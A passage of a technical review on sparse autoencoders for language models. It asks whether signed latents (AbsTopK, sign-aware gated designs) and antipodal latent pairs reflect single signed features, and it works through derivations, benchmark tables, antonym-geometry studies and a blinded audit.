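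AbsTopK solves the same problem as TopK without the nonnegativity condition. Setting the pre-activation uᵢ to zero in the code adds uᵢ² to the squared distance between the code and the pre-activations, so AbsTopK keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values to minimize this distance. Since k fixes the sparsity, the training loss is just the reconstruction error.

A TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents can copy any AbsTopK autoencoder exactly. For each signed latent, the copy has one latent with the same encoder direction, encoder offset and decoder direction, and another with all three negated. Their pre-activations are uᵢ and −uᵢ. The k largest pre-activations in the copy are therefore the k largest absolute values in the original, so the two autoencoders produce the same reconstruction. This makes AbsTopK with m latents equivalent to TopK with 2m latents in which every latent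 has a perfect antipodal partner.

According to Dorrell, the pairs that Sun and colleagues found among dense latents disappear under AbsTopK. This is expected if nonnegativity causes the split, because a second latent on the same line would now be redundant. It also agrees with the earlier result on image classifiers, where opposed filters disappeared once the activation function passed on both signs. If the pairs had another cause, such as a tendency of training to produce redundant directions, we would not expect them to disappear.

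When a latent may be negative, it can replace an antipodal pair whether the two halves represent one quantity or two unrelated features that point in opposite directions. Both kinds of pair would disappear, so this result would be much more informative about the autoencoder than about the language model.

Merging a pair also changes its activation density. If the halves are active on 8% and 7% of tokens and never together, the signed latent is active on 15%. This puts it above the 10% cutoff for dense latents, although both halves were below it. L0 stays the same because the same number of latents is active on each token. A designer who penalizes frequently active latents would need to raise the cutoff for signed ones, or the penalty would fall hardest on latents that represent both sides of a quantity.

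### A dead zone around zero

AbsTopK activates exactly k latents on every token. The Sign-Aware Gated autoencoder of Wieciech and colleagues lets the number vary, using a learned threshold on each side of zero. For a latent with decoder direction d, it first measures how far the activation vector lies along d, and then computes a gate value from the result:

t = d · (x − b_dec)

π = αt + β

The gate value π decides whether the latent is active and with which sign. The activation a is

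a = max(g₊t + m, 0) if π > δ₊

a = −max(−g₋t + m, 0) if π < −δ₋

a = 0 otherwise

Here δ₊ and δ₋ are the two thresholds, g₊ and g₋ are gains for the two sides, and m is an offset that they share. The interval between −δ₋ and δ₊ is called the dead zone.

Suppose α = 1, β = 0, m = 0, both gains are 1, δ₊ = 1 and δ₋ = 0.5. Then t = 3 gives an activation of 3, t = 0.8 and t = −0.3 both give 0, and t = −0.7 gives −0.7. The thresholds determine only whether the latent is active and don't reduce its activation, so this design avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

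The training loss has three terms. The first is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes how far π lies outside the dead zone. The third trains the gate to reconstruct x by itself, using the amount by which π exceeds a threshold as the activation and holding the decoder fixed. This term is needed because a gate that only switches on or off provides no gradient for learning the threshold. When Wieciech and colleagues removed it, 98% of latents died and only about two were active per token.

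Wieciech and colleagues recommend using one threshold and one gain for both sides, because separate settings made little difference. Separate thresholds add no flexibility, since the gate offset β can have the same effect. In the example above, a single threshold of 0.75 with β = −0.25 still activates the latent when t is above 1 or below −0.5. Sharing one gain between the sides changed R², the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, by only 0.0015.

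### How much width can a signed latent save?

Wieciech and colleagues estimate the saving by counting latents. Suppose the network has H features, the standard autoencoder gives each its own latent, and a share p of the features come in exactly opposed pairs. There are then pH/2 pairs and (1 − p)H unpaired features. With one signed latent for each pair and one for each unpaired feature, the required width is

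(1 − p)H + pH/2 = H(1 − p/2)

If all features are paired, the width halves. If 20% are paired, it falls by 10%, from 32,768 to about 29,500.

Each signed latent has three more parameters than a latent in the standard Gated design: two thresholds and a second gain. In this implementation, the encoder reuses the decoder direction, so a standard latent has about d parameters, where d is now the number of entries in x. The signed autoencoder is smaller overall if

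(1 − p/2)(d + 3) < d

which rearranges to p > 6/(d + 3). For d = 2,048, the break-even point is about 0.29%, or 48 pairs among 32,768 features. With a shared threshold and gain, the overhead is one parameter per latent and the break-even point falls to about 0.10%. AbsTopK adds no parameters, so any pair at all would save something.

The break-even point is low because three numbers add little to 2,048, and passing it doesn't guarantee a large saving. For example, the dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B make up about 0.6% of the dictionary. If every one of them had a partner, they would pass that model's break-even point, but merging them would reduce the total number of parameters by only about 0.2%.

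### Does half the width suffice?

Wieciech and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data made from signed quantities along random directions. They gave the two signs different distributions, so that positive values were larger and, by default, occurred 70% of the time. They then measured how well each autoencoder recovered the positive and negative amounts separately. A nonnegative autoencoder could use two latents for one direction, so it got credit for learning a pair. The signed autoencoder matched a nonnegative Gated one of twice its width. This result confirms the counting argument where its main assumption holds, since every feature in the data has two sides.

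A harder test used two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The activations came from the middle layer of each, at three sites: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP (the layer's other main component) and the residual stream. The test compared signed autoencoders with 16,384 latents to nonnegative Gated ones with 32,768 and with 16,384. The table gives the signed autoencoder's result minus the nonnegative one's at an L0 of 64, averaged over three training runs. The columns for dead latents are in percentage points.

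| Model and site | R², against double width | Dead latents, against double width | R², against equal width | Dead latents, against equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | −73.5 | +0.017 | −47.6 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −34.9 | −0.008 | −26.2 |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54.3 | +0.0001 | −1.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | −82.0 | +0.013 | −51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −62.2 | −0.006 | −56.8 |
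| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −41.3 | −0.002 | +10.2 |

The signed autoencoder's R² comes within 0.008 of the double-width nonnegative autoencoder's at every site and is clearly higher on MLP outputs. But doubling the width of the nonnegative autoencoder barely helped it. The extra 16,384 latents changed its R² by between −0.009 and +0.001, so a nonnegative autoencoder of half the width would have passed the same test at most sites. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that each signed latent can replace two nonnegative ones.

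Dead latents explain why. In one comparison on Pythia's MLP output, 73.2% of latents in the double-width autoencoder were dead, leaving about 8,800 in use. Only 0.4% were dead in the signed autoencoder, leaving about 16,300. The signed autoencoder therefore had nearly twice as many working latents, despite being nominally half as wide. On SmolLM3's MLP output, it had almost three times as many.

The experiment shows that the signed design leaves fewer latents dead, but it doesn't test the prediction that two-sided latents can replace a larger number of working one-sided ones. The training procedures also differed in ways that could affect how many latents die. The signed autoencoders kept their thresholds frozen for the first 40,000 or 80,000 steps, while the nonnegative ones had a warm-up of 2,000 steps. A fairer test would compare autoencoders with equal numbers of working latents, or use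 a nonnegative design that rarely produces dead ones.

The columns for equal width are the best evidence on the effect of the sign. Signed latents improve reconstruction on MLP outputs, make it slightly worse on attention outputs and hardly change it in the residual stream, where researchers have found most of the known antipodal pairs. On MLP outputs, signed latents also better preserve the language model's predictions. Wieciech and colleagues replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's performance this preserved, relative to setting the activations to zero. To preserve 75% on Pythia's MLP output, the signed autoencoder needed 50 active latents per token, while the double-width nonnegative one needed 59.

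Signed training can also fail badly. At full width on SmolLM3's residual stream, some runs ended with an R² as low as −4.3, which means the squared error was more than five times that of always predicting the average activation. The failures began when training started to update the thresholds. Starting the thresholds at small values and resetting those of dead latents prevented the failures.

### Reconstruction and steering with AbsTopK

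Zhu and colleagues report more consistent gains. They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity, and its reconstructions damaged the models' predictions least. It also performed best on a set of seven probing and steering tasks, which test whether latents match known concepts and whether changing them has the intended effect.

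The comparison with JumpReLU is less informative than the one with TopK, because Zhu and colleagues varied JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand. A JumpReLU autoencoder usually learns a separate threshold for each latent during training.

They also steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B toward safer behavior, measured with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Since steering can damage a model's general abilities, they tracked MMLU scores too. Higher scores are better on both tests. Besides the three autoencoders, they tested the difference-in-means method. Its steering direction is the average activation on labeled examples of a concept minus the average on contrasting examples.

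| Model and layer | Test | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
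| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK scored higher than the better of the two nonnegative autoencoders in every row, by 0.4 to 2.2 points on HarmBench and by 0.7 to 2.5 points on MMLU. The difference was clearest on Gemma, where steering with AbsTopK lowered the MMLU score by about one point and steering with the other two lowered it by three to four. Difference in means scored slightly better than AbsTopK on HarmBench in three of the four cases.

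Zhu and colleagues attribute these gains to the negative activations. They may be right, but steering in both directions doesn't require a signed code. A researcher can subtract the decoder direction of any latent, even one whose activation is never negative, and if the dictionary contains an antipodal pair, adding the partner has nearly the same effect. Any advantage in steering must therefore come from AbsTopK learning better directions. One possible reason is that a signed latent learns its direction from tokens with positive and negative activations, while each latent in a pair learns only from the tokens on its own side. Another is that AbsTopK has the flexibility of a TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents. Comparing it with a TopK autoencoder of double width would help separate these explanations.

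Allowing negative activations does not by itself prevent dead latents. In the benchmark by Wieciech and colleagues, AbsTopK had almost no dead latents on MLP outputs and in the residual stream, but on Pythia's attention output, 50% of its latents were dead at k = 64 and 73% at k = 16.

### Are signed dictionaries more stable?

If two training runs on the same data produce different dictionaries, it is hard to argue that either one shows the network's features. Nelson and colleagues regard opposed directions as one of three obstacles to stable autoencoders. The other two are overlapping directions among latents that are active together, and encoders too simple to find the best code. The team adopted AbsTopK to remove the opposed directions, and cites lower reconstruction error as a further reason.

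An antipodal pair violates the stability condition because its two directions can cancel. With a signed latent, tokens on both sides of the line activate the same direction. A single direction cannot cancel itself, so the line no longer violates the condition.

Nelson and colleagues report that their two final designs had lower reconstruction error and were more stable than a standard TopK autoencoder. These designs also address the other two obstacles, so we can't credit the improvement to signed latents alone.

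They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. This can happen even with signed latents. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, along with their diagonal (d₁ + d₂)/√2. The vector d₁ + d₂ then has two exact codes, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2), each using at most two latents. Two encoders could share this dictionary and still activate different latents for the same vector. Researchers who want to know whether a signed variable reappears from run to run should therefore compare activations as well as directions.

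The comparison must also account for the sign-flip ambiguity, which returns when activations may be negative. Researchers should match latents from two runs by absolute cosine similarity and, where the cosine is negative, check that the activations also have opposite signs.

Anyone who reads the latents needs a convention for which side to call positive, such as the one that is active more often. Common labeling methods also have to change. If a program collects the passages with the highest activations and asks a language model to describe them, it will miss everything on the negative side. Averages become less useful because a latent with activations of 3 and −3 on two tokens averages 0, the same as a latent that was never active.

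### Using both signs is different from having opposite meanings

Wieciech and colleagues counted how many latents use both signs. A latent counted only if it was active with each sign on at least 32 held-out tokens and varied enough in strength for its scale to be measured. The share that qualified depended heavily on the site. In the half-width autoencoders, it was 77% on SmolLM3's MLP output, 48% in Pythia's residual stream and 28% on Pythia's MLP output. The lowest share, 4%, came from the full-width autoencoder on SmolLM3's residual stream.

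They conclude that signed latents save parameters in practice, because even the lowest of these shares is about 13 times the break-even point of 0.29%. This comparison treats the share of latents as the share of features. If a share q of signed latents each replaced two features, the share of features in pairs would be 2q/(1 + q), which gives 7.5% for the lowest value and 87% for the highest. The correction strengthens their conclusion only if each two-sided latent replaces an opposed pair.

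There are several reasons to doubt that, starting with the low cutoff of 32 tokens. Each held-out portion of the data contains about 1.6 million tokens, so if the count covered a whole portion, a latent could qualify with a negative side active on only 0.002% of tokens. Such a latent might be positive on 20,000 tokens that mention a particular topic and negative on 32 unrelated tokens.

Interference could produce negative activations of this kind. Because features overlap, a latent's pre-activation usually fluctuates slightly above and below zero when its own feature is absent. A nonnegative latent discards the negative fluctuations, but a signed latent activates when one is large enough. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations from zero, a nonnegative latent activates by mistake on about 0.13% of tokens and a signed one on about 0.27%. A signed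 autoencoder of half the width would have about the same total number of mistaken activations, but half of them would be negative.

The share can also be too low, because a latent for a genuine two-sided quantity would miss the cutoff if one side were very rare in the sample, and training may fail to merge two opposed features into one latent.

Among the 64 latents with the strongest activations, Wieciech and colleagues found few with a recognizable contrast, and these were not where two-sided use was most common. There were 12 on Pythia's attention output, five in its residual stream, three on SmolLM3's attention output, and at most one in each of the other cases. One of the 12 is active in one direction on "Parent Revolution", an education campaign group, and in the other on media owned by Rupert Murdoch. The two subjects are clearly different, but it is hard to name a quantity that has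 one at each end. A later audit with blinded judges also found that the two sides rarely have opposite meanings that one can name.

Some signed latents have a simple interpretation. Zhu and colleagues give the example of latent 15741, which is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. This shows that a signed latent can correspond to a familiar contrast, but one chosen example is weak evidence about how common such latents are.

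### The price of packing two features into one latent

A signed autoencoder can put two unrelated features on one latent even if the network doesn't store them in exactly opposite directions. Wieciech and colleagues calculate the error this causes. Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions of two features, with cosine c ≤ 0. Assume the features are equally common, never occur together and always have strength 1. A single signed latent along a unit vector d has to represent both.

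When u is present, the best coefficient is u · d, which leaves a squared error of 1 − (u · d)². The same holds for v, so the average error is

1 − ½[(u · d)² + (v · d)²]

The best d points from v toward u, so that one feature gets a positive activation and the other a negative one:

d = (u − v)/‖u − v‖, where ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2c

Taking dot products gives

u · d = (1 − c)/√(2 − 2c) = √((1 − c)/2)

v · d = −√((1 − c)/2)

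Both squares equal (1 − c)/2, so the average error is

1 − (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

No other direction gives a higher average, because the average of the two squares cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (uuᵀ + vvᵀ)/2, which is (1 − c)/2.

The next table compares this error with the errors of two alternatives. The first is a signed latent that points along u. It represents v only as far as the two directions overlap, so its average error is (1 − c²)/2. The second is a nonnegative latent, which at best represents one of the two features and misses the other completely.

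| Cosine of u and v | Shared signed latent | Signed latent along u | One nonnegative latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two latents would represent the features with zero error, so an autoencoder with enough latents gains nothing by sharing one unless the features are exactly opposed. But if only one latent is available, sharing it gives a lower error than assigning it to either feature whenever c lies between −1 and 0. A shortage of latents therefore encourages packing. Signed latents are meant to allow narrower dictionaries, but designers who use them to narrow the dictionary make the problem worse.

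When u and v are at right angles, sharing a latent has no advantage, and every direction in their plane gives the same error of 0.5. The reconstruction error then doesn't determine the latent's direction, which could differ between training runs. Packing could therefore undo some of the stability that signed latents provide.

The formula also gives a way to check suspicious latents. Unrelated directions in 2,048 dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so combining two of them into one latent would lose about half of each feature. If a two-sided latent accurately reconstructs the features on both sides, those features must already lie in nearly opposite directions in the network, so the autoencoder did not create the opposition. The network itself may still have placed two unrelated features in opposite directions.

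## Are opposite meanings stored in opposite directions?

So far we have started with two opposite directions and tried to find out what they represent. We can also start with two opposite meanings, such as happy and sad, and measure the angle between their directions. If a network represents these meanings as d and −d, an autoencoder with nonnegative activations should find an antipodal pair whose labels are antonyms.

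### Antonym latents in Gemma Scope

An informal study posted on an online forum made this measurement at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers picked 20 pairs of opposite concepts by searching the automatically written labels of Gemma Scope latents. They compared every combination when several latents fitted a concept, and they drew 20 random pairs of latents as a control.

The average cosine for antonym pairs was close to that for random pairs, for both encoder and decoder directions and at both layers, though a few antonym pairs had unusual cosines. The method can detect a relationship where one exists, since the cosine between a latent's encoder direction and its own decoder direction averaged 0.72 to 0.76.

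The researchers then searched each dictionary for the most opposed decoder directions. These are some of the pairs they found:

| Layer | Decoder cosine | Label of one latent | Label of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.991 | "Great" in phrases or titles | questions and conversions about measurements |
| 10 | −0.962 | sports injuries | celestial bodies and their influence |
| 10 | −0.920 | cooking and recipes | baseball games and players |
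| 20 | −0.992 | the beginning of a text | technical and programming jargon |
| 20 | −0.961 | data structures in programming | audio synthesis and electronic music |

None of the ten most opposed pairs at either layer is labeled with antonyms. At layer 10, the tenth pair has a cosine of −0.92, so no antonym pair in the sample can be more opposed than that. If the 20 pairs were a random sample, finding no antonyms would still be compatible with a true share of up to about 14%. But the researchers chose the pairs by hand, and a latent labeled "hot" may detect the word "hot" rather than measure temperature. The study makes it unlikely that antonym latents are usually antipodal, but a minority could be.

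The search also shows that opposed latents are rare. Ten pairs contain 20 latents, or 0.12% of the layer 10 dictionary. In an informal count for a TopK autoencoder with about 256,000 latents, trained on GPT-4, 286 latents (0.11%) had a partner with a cosine below −0.9, and 1,314 had one below −0.7. Neither count required both the encoders and the decoders to be opposed, so both are upper limits on the number of latents in true antipodal pairs.

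A small steering test gave mixed results. If "happy" and "sad" were opposite directions, subtracting one would have the same effect as adding the other. The researchers steered 20 replies to "How are you?" in each way and had GPT-4o judge them. Adding "sad" produced 8 sad replies, but subtracting "happy" produced only 2. The gap was smaller for happy replies. Adding "happy" produced 7 happy replies and 1 that turned from sad to happy, while subtracting "sad" produced 3 happy replies and 3 that turned from sad to happy. Twenty replies are too few to show whether the two directions are opposites.

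### Presence, absence and contrast

Whether two concepts look opposite depends on where one measures from. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of two-valued concept. A binary feature records whether an attribute is present, such as whether a word names an animal. A binary contrast compares two particular attributes, such as male and female.

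In their definition, a direction represents a concept if moving along it makes the concept more likely in the model's output without disturbing other concepts. For example, moving along the animal direction must not change the relative odds of mammals and birds. Park and colleagues prove that if a binary feature has such a direction ℓ, one can choose the origin so that every output word, with vector g, satisfies

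ℓ · g = b (with b > 0) if the word has the attribute

ℓ · g = 0 if it does not

Words that do not name animals therefore lie at zero, not on the negative side, so a nonnegative autoencoder needs only one latent for the attribute. In Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model, the researchers used 70% of the words in each of 593 noun groups to estimate the group's direction. As predicted, the remaining words projected close to b and random words close to zero.

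A contrast is the difference between two such vectors, for example ℓ(female) − ℓ(male). Swapping the two vectors reverses the sign of the difference, so a contrast defines an axis with two ends. Researchers often estimate such an axis with the difference-in-means method, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) does for arguments that the model labels valid or invalid.

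However, any two different averages define an axis, so the existence of an axis is no evidence of opposite directions. Measured from their midpoint, any two vectors u and w are exactly opposite:

u − (u + w)/2 = (u − w)/2

w − (u + w)/2 = −(u − w)/2

An autoencoder measures directions from its decoder offset instead. Most tokens are neither happy nor sad, so the offset does not have to lie between the two. Suppose happy is e + v and sad is e − v, where e is a direction for emotion in general, v is a perpendicular direction for pleasantness, and both have length 1. Happy and sad are then at right angles, as in the earlier case of a signed quantity that varies only when another concept is present.

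The representations of antonyms probably share a large component, because antonyms occur in similar contexts. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, note that "happy" and "sad" both appear with words such as "person", "feeling" and "day". They found that cosine similarity barely separates antonyms from synonyms in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the two larger models, the cosines for all kinds of word pairs moved toward 1. Yet a linear classifier given the average activation over a prompt containing both words recognized antonyms with up to 98% accuracy in Llama. The models therefore have information about the relation, but this does not imply that the two words lie at opposite ends of a line.

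In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method of Park and colleagues to emotion words and reported that the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly at right angles. Park replied that their plot did not use an estimate of the joy vector. With both vectors estimated, the cosine was 0.22, so they point slightly in the same direction. In the example above, a shared part about 1.26 times as long as v would produce this cosine even though the remaining parts of the two vectors were exactly opposite.

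Removing what opposite meanings share can reveal the axis that separates them. *Sparse Autoencoder Emotion Analysis in Gemma 3 1B* applied principal component analysis to activations on stories about 12 emotions. The first component, which explained 36% of the variance, separated happy from sad. The study also found no overlap between the latents exclusive to each emotion, but that is true by definition and gives no information about the angles between those latents. Even the first-component result is weak evidence because the study used only 24 generated stories.

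A stricter test of a contrast is whether the same axis separates different pairs of words. If gender is one variable, the step from "man" to "woman" should equal the step from "king" to "queen", and the four vectors should form a parallelogram. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues searched for such parallelograms among autoencoder latents and at first found mostly noise. Removing irrelevant directions, such as word length, greatly improved the parallelograms. Other differences between words can therefore hide a contrast, although the AbsTopK latent for "man" and "woman" shows that an autoencoder can sometimes represent one directly.

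### Categories with three or more values

The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish cannot all point in opposite directions to one another, because a direction has only one opposite. Park and colleagues represent a category by the shape whose corners are the vectors of its values. They prove that this shape is a simplex if, roughly, suitable contexts can lead the model to assign any combination of probabilities to the values. A simplex with k corners spans k − 1 dimensions, so it is a line segment for two values, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

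If the corners are equally far apart and one measures from the center, the k vectors have equal lengths and add up to zero. With each length set to 1 and every pair having cosine c, the squared length of the sum is

k + k(k − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(k − 1)

The cosine is −1 for two values, −0.5 for three and −0.33 for four. Even if the encoder directions formed the same shape, the antipodality score for three values would be only 0.25, below the cutoff of 0.9. The cosines can be even higher when measured from a different origin.

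*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes research in which the categories of classification networks converged to the corners of a simplex in the final layer. It also describes later research that derived a similar structure for next-token prediction.

But a simplex is weak evidence that a model has organized a category. Golechha and colleagues found simplices for categories of random objects, and even in a model with random, untrained output vectors. They point out that simplices are the normal outcome in a space of 2,048 dimensions. They also argue that the method's whitening step, which rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction, makes most concepts nearly perpendicular.

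Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and added several. In one, the predicted right angles between broader and narrower concepts appeared with the real word vectors but disappeared when the researchers shuffled them. This supports the result on hierarchies more than the one on simplices. Still, if three directions almost never fall on one line by chance, an explanation is needed only when they do.

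According to *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, the days of the week and the months of the year each lie on a circle, in order. If the months were evenly spaced, March would be exactly opposite September when measured from the center, though few people would call them antonyms. Opposite directions can therefore come from a cycle, rather than from a single signed variable or from packing.

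### How unrelated features come to share a line

Packing features into fewer dimensions can put two of them in opposite directions even if their meanings are unrelated. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

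A smaller version with two features and one dimension shows why this works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives the network's formulas, in which W holds the feature directions:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the network stores only the difference h = x₁ − x₂, and its two outputs are max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Stored value h | Output |
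|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, because the ReLU removes the negative signal that the feature causes in the other output. When both occur, they cancel. The squared error is then twice the square of the smaller value, so the error in the third row is 0.72.

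Sharing is worthwhile if the two features are rarely present together. Suppose that each feature is present on a share p of inputs, independently of the other, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average squared error with sharing is p²/3. If the network instead stored only one feature and always output the average value of the other, the error would be p/3 − p²/4.

| Share of inputs with each feature | Error if both share the line | Error if one is dropped |
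|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 0.013 | 0.057 |
| 80% | 0.213 | 0.107 |

Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The calculation does not depend on what the features mean. In Bal's toy model, independent features also ended up in almost exactly opposite directions.

The calculation also suggests that antonyms are poor candidates for packing. If two features with p = 5% occurred together half the time, sharing a line would cause an error of 0.0083, ten times the error for independent features. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) examined 383 antonym pairs in 17.7 million English sentences. Depending on the part of speech, 91% to 99% of the pairs appeared in the same sentence significantly more often than chance, compared with 24% to 36% of unrelated pairs. The antonyms were also close together,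 11 to 18 words apart on average.

This argument applies mainly to features that persist across a passage. A latent for the current word cannot conflict with one for its antonym, because each token contains only one of the two words. But in a later layer, the activations at one token can carry information about both.

It is uncertain how much of this packing occurs in language models. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so a large model has less need to put two features on the same line.

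For individual latents, there is therefore fairly strong evidence that opposite meanings need not have opposite directions, mainly because so few latents have an opposed partner. This evidence does not rule out a signed variable masked by a component that the latents share. Opposite directions without opposite meanings certainly occur in toy models, where the designers know the features. In language models, the evidence for them is largely automatically written labels, like those in the Gemma Scope study. These labels can miss a real contrast, especially for frequently active latents whose apparent subject changes from text to text.

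## Does a pair show that the model holds one signed feature?

An antipodal pair shows that activations lie on both sides of the autoencoder's offset along one line. At least four arrangements inside a language model could cause this:

- A signed variable. The model computes one quantity that moves both ways from a resting value, like the pressure reading, and later layers use it as one number.
- Two exclusive concepts. A word cannot be both French and German, so a model could store the two languages at opposite ends of a line without conflict, while later layers check for each one separately.
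- A one-sided quantity. Distance from the start of a text never falls below zero, but it produces a pair if the autoencoder's offset lies inside its range. The autoencoder, not the model, then determines where one latent stops and the other starts.
- Packing. Legal contracts and birdsong share a line only because they rarely occur together.

A signed variable and a one-sided quantity are each a single feature of the model. Exclusive concepts and packing both involve two features.

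### What each explanation predicts

Several observations that seem to support a signed variable are consistent with all four explanations. Opposed encoders largely keep the two latents from being active together, whatever the line represents. A signed latent can also replace the pair under each explanation.

The 50% limit on each latent's density does not distinguish between the explanations either. Dorrell derives this limit for a single quantity, but also analyzes mutually exclusive categories. Suppose two such categories lie in exactly opposite directions and some tokens belong to neither. If each category is present on at most half of the tokens, giving each its own latent meets Dorrell's necessary condition for a local optimum.

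A pair's failure to merge into one signed latent is also weak evidence against a single signed feature. Wieciech and colleagues built artificial data from 16 exactly opposed pairs of features in two dimensions, and trained a signed autoencoder with one latent per pair. When two or more pairs were active in each input, fewer than 5% of the pairs merged. Sixteen lines in a plane are far more crowded than the directions in a language model, but the test shows that training can fail to merge features that are exactly opposed.

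Other observations are more useful:

| Observation | Signed variable | Exclusive concepts | One-sided quantity | Packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where tokens lie on the line | usually a cluster at rest, with values on both sides | a cluster at rest and a group toward each end | spread over a range, with any cluster at its end | a cluster at rest and a group toward each end |
| Influences from both ends at one token | a correct value in between | impossible | does not apply | the two cancel and the model loses both |
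| Pushing from rest in either direction | one property rises or falls | one concept or the other appears | one property rises or falls | one of two unrelated concepts appears |
| Moving the offset along the line | many more active latents | many more active latents | about as many or fewer | many more active latents |
| Training from other random weights | same line, same zero | same line, same zero | same line, but the zero may move | same line, same zero |

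If many tokens cluster at a resting value, moving the offset away from that value activates a latent on all of them. A quantity spread evenly over its range has no such cluster, and a signed variable can be spread this way too. The test can therefore support a resting value but can't rule out a signed variable.

A related test is to train the autoencoder on texts of a different length. If a pair tracks distance from the start and the autoencoder uses an L1 penalty, the median rule puts the zero near token 512 for texts of 1,024 tokens and near token 128 for texts of 256 tokens. If the zero is instead a resting value that the model itself uses, it should not move. For JumpReLU and TopK, the position of the zero is harder to predict, but a large shift would still suggest that it depends on the training data.

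Pushing along the line tests how later layers use it. If they use it as one number, a push from zero in one direction raises certain outputs and a push in the other lowers them. If they apply a ReLU to each side, a push toward birdsong adds birdsong but cannot lower contracts, which is already at zero. Bal saw this effect through a programming error, when the first version of the steering code pushed a latent the wrong way. The toy model's output ReLU removed the result, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

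A signed variable is not always clearly distinct from a pair of mutually exclusive concepts. If later layers read "French" and "German" as a single number, the model is using a signed variable, even though people have a separate name for each end.

### A blinded audit of what the two sides mean

Wieciech and colleagues ran the largest test of meaning, an audit added to their study of signed autoencoders. They sampled 150 latents that use both signs, 25 from each combination of model and site, covering a range of activation densities and balances between the two signs. They fixed the random seed before looking at any text.

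For each side of a latent, they collected 12 passages, eight with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. Each passage showed a highlighted token with up to 31 tokens before it and up to 31 after, but not the activation's size or sign. Two language model judges first described each side, then classified the relation between the sides as a coherent opposition, the same domain without opposition, unrelated, or indeterminate.

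The judges also saw several kinds of control item:

- 30 random pairings of sides from different latents
- 30 signed latents from AbsTopK, the design by Zhu and colleagues
- 30 pairs of nearly opposite latents from nonnegative Gated autoencoders
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent
- 10 calibration items with known answers

The judges reached a consensus on 135 signed latents and found coherent opposition in 2 of them (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%). They found it in none of the random pairings. One of the two latents, in Pythia-1B's residual stream, separates concrete, countable nouns from abstract plural ones, a contrast both judges described independently. The latent could represent concreteness as a graded variable, or two mutually exclusive classes of noun.

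The judges' most common verdict was "unrelated":

| Items | Share judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Signed latents | 64% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Nearly opposite Gated pairs | 63% |
| Random pairings | 65% |
| Two halves of the same side | 25% |

By this measure, the two latents of a Gated pair had no more in common than two random latents. But the measure is imprecise, because the judges achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance agreement (κ = 0.50). If chance alone would produce 45% agreement, they agreed on about 73% of items.

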